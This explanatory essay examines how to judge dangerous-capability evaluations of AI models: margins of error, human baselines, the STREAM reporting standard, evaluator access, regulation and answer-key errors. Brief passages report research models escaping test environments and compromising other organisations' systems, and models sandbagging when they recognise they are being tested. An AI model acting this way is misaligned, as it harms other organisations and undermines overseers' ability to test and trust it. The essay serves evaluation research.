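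The bound also accounts only for chance. If the prompts were poor or the model was holding back, a thousand failures would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, and some in AISI's July cyber tests were not.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a model that always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs, which gives a lower bound of about 78% on its success rate there. But it attacked the same simulated company in every run. Another hundred runs would make the estimate for that company more precise but wouldn't show how the model would do against a different one.

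### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. In a driving-theory test, benchmark accuracy is like a learner's expected mark on one particular paper, and generalised accuracy is like her expected mark across all the papers the examiners could have set.

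Repeated runs do much more for the first than for the second. Let *B* be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. Let *W* be the variance within questions, meaning how much its results differ from run to run on the same question. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(*W* / *nk*)

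generalised accuracy: √(*B* / *n* + *W* / *nk*)

For a model that scores 50%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.25. The table uses the 52-question test again and assumes that *B* and *W* each make up half of that total.

| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.6 points | ±13.6 points |
| 5 | ±4.3 points | ±10.5 points |
| 20 | ±2.1 points | ±9.8 points |

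However many times the evaluators repeat these questions, the second margin never falls below 9.6 points. Only new questions would reduce it further.

NIST's *New Report* describes the same pattern in real data. The usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy, though more runs could narrow the latter. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. So a developer can truthfully report that its new model beat the old one on a test without having shown that the new model is better at that kind of question.

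Most claims about dangerous capabilities concern generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy across all questions of the kind tested, because attackers are not limited to the questions on the test. A developer that quotes the narrower interval, which covers accuracy on the test questions alone, understates the uncertainty in those claims.

To estimate generalised accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have used for a long time and AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version with an effect for each AI model and one for each question, it looks like this:

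log(*p<sub>ij</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)) = *θ<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>j</sub>*

*p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly on one run, so the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much they vary. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) and a 27% chance on a hard one (*d* = 2). A model's generalised accuracy is its average chance over the whole bell curve, and its benchmark accuracy is its average chance over the questions on the test.

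Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 leading models' results from three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). The mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. The simple version above also assumes that the same questions are hard for every model, which would be wrong for a model with special training in one field.

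The method also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different things, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a test designer can't safely assume that a model that fails the "easy" questions will also fail the "hard" ones.

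Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why an average score isn't enough. A set of models scored about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, their results were fairly consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. When judging whether an argument was logically valid, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

These methods are sensible but fit large question sets better than most dangerous-capability evaluations. The mixed model treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, but specialists usually pick the tasks in a biology or cyber test by hand, and nobody has a list of all the relevant tasks to sample from. Also, 21 experimental results or two cyber ranges provide very little data for estimating *σ*.

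### Comparing a model with people

A human baseline has a margin of error. Suppose 12 experts average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points between experts. The standard error of their average is 15 / √12, or 4.3 points. A model that scores 50% on 52 questions has a standard error of 6.9 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.9² + 4.3²), or about 8 points. The model's lead is therefore 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points.

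The true difference could plausibly range from 6 points in the experts' favour to 26 in the model's. A developer could not use this result to show that its model outperforms experts. The lack of a significant difference would not be reassuring either, because the data are also consistent with the model leading by 20 points. In this example, using four times as many experts would reduce the margin of error only to about 14 points, while using four times as many questions would reduce it to about 11.

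If the experts and the model answered the same questions, the errors in their scores are not fully independent, since an easy set would have raised both. Evaluators can take advantage of this by comparing results question by question. Say one model gets 26 of 52 questions right and another gets 20. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference is about 12 percentage points, plus or minus 19. But if the first model solved every question the second did and six more, all six disagreements favour the first model. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all six would favour the same model only about 3% of the time.

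Models are much harder to compare on a small number of long tasks. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version succeeded in six of ten. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. It may well have been better, but these runs alone are weak evidence of that.

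### Who the humans were

People's test scores depend on how evaluators recruited and paid them and how much time they gave them. A reader who knows only that a model "beat experts" can't tell how impressive that is.

A developer should recruit people who suit its claim, such as specialists in the field of the test if it argues that a model knows less than a specialist, or beginners without AI if it argues that the model would help a beginner. The number of people matters more than the number of answers. Twelve experts who answer 50 questions each provide 600 answers, and treating these as independent would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The real margin is at least 8 points if the experts differ as much as in the example above, because another 12 people might have been noticeably better or worse.

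The way participants are paid affects their effort. If a scientist who normally earns $80 an hour gets $20 for each question she answers, she is earning less than her usual rate once she spends more than 15 minutes on a question. A fee per question therefore rewards speed, while an hourly wage alone gives her no particular reason to answer correctly. An hourly wage with a bonus for correct answers, which resembles what Active Site paid its novices, is probably the best simple arrangement. Low pay also affects who takes part, because the most sought-after specialists are the most likely to refuse.

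Time limits can matter just as much. SecureBio gave virologists 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a model that outscores them has outscored experts working under that limit. This may be the right comparison if the worry is that a model can give an amateur quick advice, but it is a poor one if the attacker could hire an expert for a month.

The people and the model should also have the same number of attempts and comparable tools. It has become harder to ensure that the people work without AI. An expert who takes the test at home might secretly use a chatbot, which would move the human baseline closer to the model's score and make the model look less exceptional than it is.

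These errors bias the comparison in different directions. A model looks more dangerous when compared with tired, underpaid or rushed experts, and safer when compared with a hand-picked group of top experts. A reviewer who doesn't know how the evaluators chose the experts can't tell in which direction to correct the result.

### What official guidance recommends

Government bodies have started to write guidance on some of this. NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released on 30 January 2026. The guide is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff who run tests that a computer can score.

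The three parts of NIST's guide cover planning, running and reporting a test. NIST advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, then to record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. It recommends test procedures that allow fair comparisons between models, resemble real use and keep costs under control. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, highlights NIST's warning that internet access may let a model look up the answers. NIST also asks evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals and to claim no more than the test supports.

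The most substantial public comment on the statistics is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability, a combined measure that includes how consistently a model behaves, barely improved. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty.

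A single run can't show how reliably an agent solves each task. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both would score about 70% on a single run. Researchers at Princeton University point out that a company using the first agent can find out which tasks to keep away from it, whereas the second fails unpredictably. But an attacker who can try again would prefer the second, because it would solve about 97% of the tasks within three attempts, while the first would still solve only 70%. Unreliability can therefore make a model a poor product and also make it more dangerous when misused.

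In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil-society organisations praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible. But according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the coalition mainly wanted explicit civil-rights requirements and benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending. These requests have little bearing on tests for weapons or cyberattacks. NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public ones may not be typical.

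As of early December 2026, NIST seems not to have published a final version of AI 800-2. Its list of updates doesn't show one, and an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still cited the draft in July.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It was the network's first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network recommends running each question several times, giving an interval around every result, and using a power analysis to decide how many questions a test needs. It adds that human baselines should be statistically robust, but gives no advice on recruitment, pay or time. It also warns that a model's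 answers can vary even when evaluators set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

The network asks evaluators to explain how they combine repeated attempts, because the method changes what they measure. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt and makes five attempts at each, its average score is 20%. It will solve about 67% of the tasks at least once, but only about 6% in three or more attempts. The 67% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, and the average is a better guide for a novice who can't.

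One of the network's recommendations is hard to apply to small tests. Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well may fit the prompts to quirks of the particular questions, so the network advises using separate questions for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a 52-question test, a quarter is only 13 questions, and a score of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. With so few questions, evaluators would do better to adjust their prompts on other material and keep the whole test for the score.

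The network's guide does not cover agent tests or human uplift studies. NIST has begun to fill the gap on uplift studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, opened a draft on them for comment until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses).

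## Reporting results and giving outsiders access

Most people who want to judge a dangerous-capability test have only the developer's account of it. Suppose a company reports that its model averaged 47% on a private biology test, safely below the 60% it would consider worrying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example that shows how much such a report can omit. The model in the example averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. Its average is 63.7% when it has better tools, more computing power and the best of five answers to each question.

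If a company published only the 47%, the figure would be accurate, but readers could not tell that the model exceeded the threshold under other conditions. A report of the 63.7% should also explain that someone chose the best of the five answers using an answer key, which a novice attacker would not have.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a standard for reporting written tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and elsewhere published it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six parts.

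| Part | What the developer should disclose | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Test construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the graders worked | Whether a lost mark is the model's fault or the marker's |
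| Elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget | Whether the model could have done better |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference is more than luck |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had | Whether 60% is a good score |
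| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

Some of the criteria in the last part cover things that scientific papers rarely mention. Developers should state how long their safety team had to consider the results before release, because some teams in the past had only days or even hours. They should also predict how much users will improve the model's performance over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. Finally, they should say whether they pre-registered their interpretation, just as Hong and colleagues pre-registered the plan for their laboratory trial.

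Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. For a human baseline, the report must state the number of participants and their qualifications to earn half a point, and must also describe how the testers recruited them to earn the whole point. Only information in the model report itself counts. If a benchmark's paper gives expert scores and the developer leaves them out of the model report, the developer gets no credit for them. Otherwise, readers would have to collect the evidence for a safety claim from several documents.

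STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not its quality. A developer can get full marks on one criterion without comparing its automated grader with human experts, as long as it says so and briefly explains why. That is reasonable for a disclosure standard, because readers who know that nobody checked the grader can trust the test's results less. But a very poor test could earn a perfect STREAM score, and a good test could score badly if its developer said little about it. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

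The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, with only preliminary advice on human uplift studies. Its creators think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The extension would need more criteria, because STREAM has none on whether anyone examined the traces of successful runs. Milner and colleagues examined such traces and found that agents had recovered many flags without a demonstrated exploit.

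### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did. They were among the most detailed of their time, so they probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

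For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one person did the initial scoring for Gemini. The researchers also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were well qualified to apply it but not neutral about whether its requirements are reasonable.

They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives. For example, a test marked by people doesn't need the three criteria on automated graders, and a test with a human baseline doesn't need the two for tests without one. Of the 23, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but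 only 8 of 22 for its long written questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation and a clear statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, which would support quite different claims. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

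An omission can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question. When SecureBio tested both models on the harder version, with several correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who relied on OpenAI's scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1. This was hardly deceptive, since OpenAI did say which version it had used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

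Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, which is much more worrying than a modest gain over its predecessor. They acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which biases the comparison on that test in Gemini's favor.

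As of early December 2026, there seems to be no second version of STREAM and no scores based on it after those from 2025. The closest equivalent is Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarizes side by side what eight developers disclosed but does not use STREAM's criteria. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to current reports. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's recent system cards support this, as they give indicative thresholds for several tests and explain where the thresholds came from.

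A reporting standard also doesn't help when a developer publishes no report. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv describes testing the wrong OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on LAB-Bench by mistake, at a cost of $6,000. The model scored a surprisingly high 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools eight weeks later. Parv looked for OpenAI's own results for comparison and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. Reading figures is not a dangerous skill, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had improved as much at dangerous ones.

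### When details are dangerous to publish

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of the details STREAM recommends reporting. A detailed account of a biology test might contain facts that help an attacker (an information hazard) or draw attackers' attention to a promising idea (an attention hazard). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on discussions among experts for its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which proposes dividing the results of biology tests into three tiers according to these risks.

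In the first, public tier, developers would share their main findings, their scores on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also get fully specified threat models, in-depth methods and a detailed interpretation of the results. Developers would share private data sets and a model's specific vulnerabilities only in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many items could move between tiers depending on what a test found.

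The middle tier causes the most trouble for outside readers because it contains the threat model and the interpretation, which connect a score to a claim about danger. The public would learn what the model scored but see much less of the argument that the score is reassuring. STREAM asks for a less detailed threat model, covering the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the abilities that would help, so a developer could probably meet both documents' requirements there. But a developer that followed the Forum's tiers strictly would find it hard to get full marks for interpretation under STREAM.

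Developers keep details secret to protect commercial methods and prevent contamination of their test questions, as well as to prevent misuse. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluators also need to keep developers from seeing unpublished test questions. These concerns are legitimate, but they don't justify leaving out everything. Developers could report the number of questions and runs, the graders' qualifications and the test's scale without helping anyone build a weapon. Anthropic omitted the scale when it set its puzzling fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4.

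McCaslin and colleagues suggest two ways to handle genuinely sensitive details. A developer can black out parts of a sample question, so that readers still see how difficult it is and what kind of answer it requires. Or it can show the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. The developer then gets the same credit under STREAM as it would for publishing the details.

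This is a sensible compromise, but such a statement provides much less information than publication would. Readers can't examine the details, so they have to trust the body's competence and independence. The statement may also be too brief to be informative. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave METR a one-line assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is only mildly useful, because two weak tests can easily agree. A good statement would cover what the body examined, how long it had, what it could not check and how confident it was. Even then, only people with access to the model and the questions could repeat the test.

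In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz makes a similar complaint about the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but outsiders could not have discovered the incidents themselves and had no way to reproduce or verify them.

### Three levels of access

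Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims directly if they have enough access to the model. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Ask questions and read the model's reasoning, with filters on or off, including on a version that doesn't refuse | Train the model on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word | Inspect and change the model's internal workings |
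| Information | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, safeguards, and brief assurances about internal tests | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater abilities | Models whose release depends on the result |

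The probabilities in Level 2 can replace a lot of repeated testing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only ask the question would need 100 runs to estimate that chance to within about 9 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can get it from a single run, provided the model answers immediately without reasoning first. The evaluator still needs many questions, and the method helps little with long agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of choices.

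Being able to train the model matters more for ruling out danger, because evaluators can then do some of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss and bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. At Level 3, they can also look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

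More access brings more risk. An evaluator might leak a way around the safeguards, and someone who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting how long accounts last and recording what evaluators do. They consider Level 2 access clearly feasible for developers. They found no case of outside evaluators getting Level 3 access to a closed model, so the benefits of Level 3 are a reasonable inference from research on open models.

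In practice, time was often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days in Level 1. In a week they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat ones that failed. A developer can't fully make up for a short deadline by sharing more documents, because evaluators won't have time to read them.

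### Access and evidence

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't examine those procedures by querying the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

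Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that this access produces useful results. The title is right as a matter of logic, because an evaluator with complete access to a model can still run a contaminated test, use too few questions or choose the wrong threat. Batalis's questions about what the testers measured and what claims that supports apply equally to outsiders and developers. Readers who are told that "independent experts tested the model for a month" learn how much work the experts did, but still need to know what they found and how.

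SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of outside access that produced evidence. SecureBio states in its public report that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters and that the main scores come from a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch. Readers can therefore tell that the scores reflect the model's knowledge rather than what the filters would let through. SecureBio's policy is to publish separately from developers when it thinks transparency requires it.

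The right to publish matters because evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to let evaluators describe their methods, their access and any disagreements with company staff.

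Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's own standard for independence, AEF-1, is too weak. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it. Evaluators also risk not being invited back if they publish harsh findings, and the standard cannot remove that subtler pressure. These problems don't prove that any particular result is biased, but they are a good reason to want the methods published, since readers can check a method without having to trust the evaluator.

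OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring valid tests. Developers of models that pose systemic risks can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code calls for rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result reflects what the testers meant to measure and not a fault in the set-up.

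The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it does not specify what access should include. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels partly to fill that gap. They argue that the Code requires at least Level 1, but accept that others may read it differently.

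It is much easier to require valid evaluations than to check that they are valid. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers still have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. They also mostly test the ordinary public version of a model and give less consistent attention to versions for vetted users, which may have fewer safeguards.

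California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

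A law that holds companies to their own promises can require only what they promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something, and a company might even reduce its legal risk by promising less.

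New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A developer could meet a duty to publish by accurately describing a poor test.

An Illinois law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits improve validity will depend on what the auditors examine. They could confirm that a company ran every test listed in its framework without checking whether those tests measure the danger. To check that, they would need the kind of detail specified in STREAM and enough expertise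 to judge it.

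## Reviewing with more than one kind of expertise

An auditor with full access to a test can still miss a flaw that she lacks the knowledge to recognise. Two kinds of knowledge matter most. A domain expert, such as a virologist for biological risks or a penetration tester for cyber risks, can judge whether a question is realistic and its official answer correct. A measurement specialist, who knows test design, experiments or statistics, can judge whether the score supports the conclusion. If each regularly misses what the other would catch, a review needs both. Published audits and critiques allow a rough check of whether this happens, because they show who made an error, who found it and what the finder had to know.

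### Errors in the answer key

A reviewer who knows only statistics is unlikely to notice that an official answer is wrong. Models that answer correctly lose the mark, so the question just looks hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study that used physics questions, gives an example. One question, about how long a material survives repeated stress, depends on the maximum number of stress cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that chose it would lose the mark however well it reasoned. The researchers picked 90 questions for their main study and had to drop 11, some because they had more than one defensible answer and others because they made no physical sense.

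Those questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research. It found about 29% of those answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

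The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had graduate degrees in their fields, so they didn't lack domain knowledge. But the organisers asked them to check that each question followed the guidelines, and did not expect them to confirm that the worked solution was fully accurate. Reviewers could skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes, and many of the questions would take a specialist far longer.

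The organisers later defended a lower figure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. They point out that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. In several cases, confirming an answer depended on something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. These are fair points, but 18% is still a lot. If all the disputed answers in these fields were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82% on them, and someone unaware of the errors could conclude that it still had plenty to learn.

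The organisers probably made the problem worse by accepting only questions that leading models failed. Understanding why takes statistics more than chemistry. If 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong official answer, and the models fail 15% of the 950 sound ones, about 143 sound questions pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also pass, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the question writer. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the drafts to about 26% of those that pass (50 / 193), before any human reviewer has looked at them. The true numbers are unknown, but any test that keeps only the questions models fail will concentrate errors in this way.

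An audit of *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering benchmark, found a similar concentration of flaws among the hardest questions. Twenty-two research groups built the benchmark, which includes 380 multiple-choice questions. The groups reviewed their own questions, and a central team then checked them again. After testing 21 models, the researchers took the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and the 20 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the two sets together and, without revealing which questions came from which set, had experts from 17 groups cast 231 votes on whether to keep, revise or remove each one.

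The audit found that revision or removal was needed for 21 of the 40 questions, all of which had passed both earlier checks. These included 16 of the 20 hardest questions and five of the 20 easiest. The auditors blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer. Flawed questions therefore probably caused many of the models' failures.

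Ye and colleagues withheld the flagged questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359. The best model scored 90%. On the original 380 it could have scored as little as 86%, if it had missed all 16 hard questions that the audit flagged. That four-point difference is small but would matter near a threshold. The audit can't be used to estimate how many of BioEVAL's questions are faulty, because the researchers chose the 40 for being extreme. If the 340 unaudited questions had problems at the same rate as the easiest ones (25%), there would be another 85 to fix, though many might need only minor changes of wording.

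Neither benchmark tests dangerous abilities, and Humanity's Last Exam bars content about weapons of mass destruction. But the tests developers use for biological danger also rely on answer keys written by specialists, and they cover subjects where fewer people can check the answers.

A domain expert may also be expert in only part of the domain. Eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 questions from *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, while one of them scored 94.1% within his own area. A panel of chemists may therefore include nobody who is well qualified to check a particular chemistry question.

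### Errors in the comparison

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), researchers at MIT and SecureBio, studied whether publishing a model's weights could help people obtain a dangerous virus. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, they gave 17 people web access and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, and the other had been modified to answer them. All but one participant found the modified version much more helpful. Nobody got all the information they would have needed, but one came close.

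The study had no group that used only the internet. Comparing the two versions therefore shows how much information the safeguards blocked, but not whether either version gave people more than they could have found with a search engine. Participants also searched the web, so some of what they learned may not have come from the model. *Propaganda or Science*, a blog post about the evidence for restricting open models, criticised a chain of policy citations for resting on a single experiment without a control group.

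The team had considered this problem before running the study. One member later explained publicly that they had discussed including an internet-only group and decided against it, and agreed that it would have made the study much more rigorous. They had underestimated how much leaving it out would weaken their conclusion, or at least how much readers would mind. So although the team knew a great deal of biology and spotting the flaw requires none, this is not a clear example of domain experts missing an error of measurement.

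OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people answer written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The version given to experts did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

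The disputed part of the study was its statistics, though it had plenty of domain expertise. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and an expert with a PhD in virology marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. A second expert then confirmed the marks.

OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50, a result was significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 0.1% of the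 time.

The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 improved experts' scores on one task by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test would detect the improvement about 87% of the time, but a test at the 0.1% standard would detect it only about 34% of the time.

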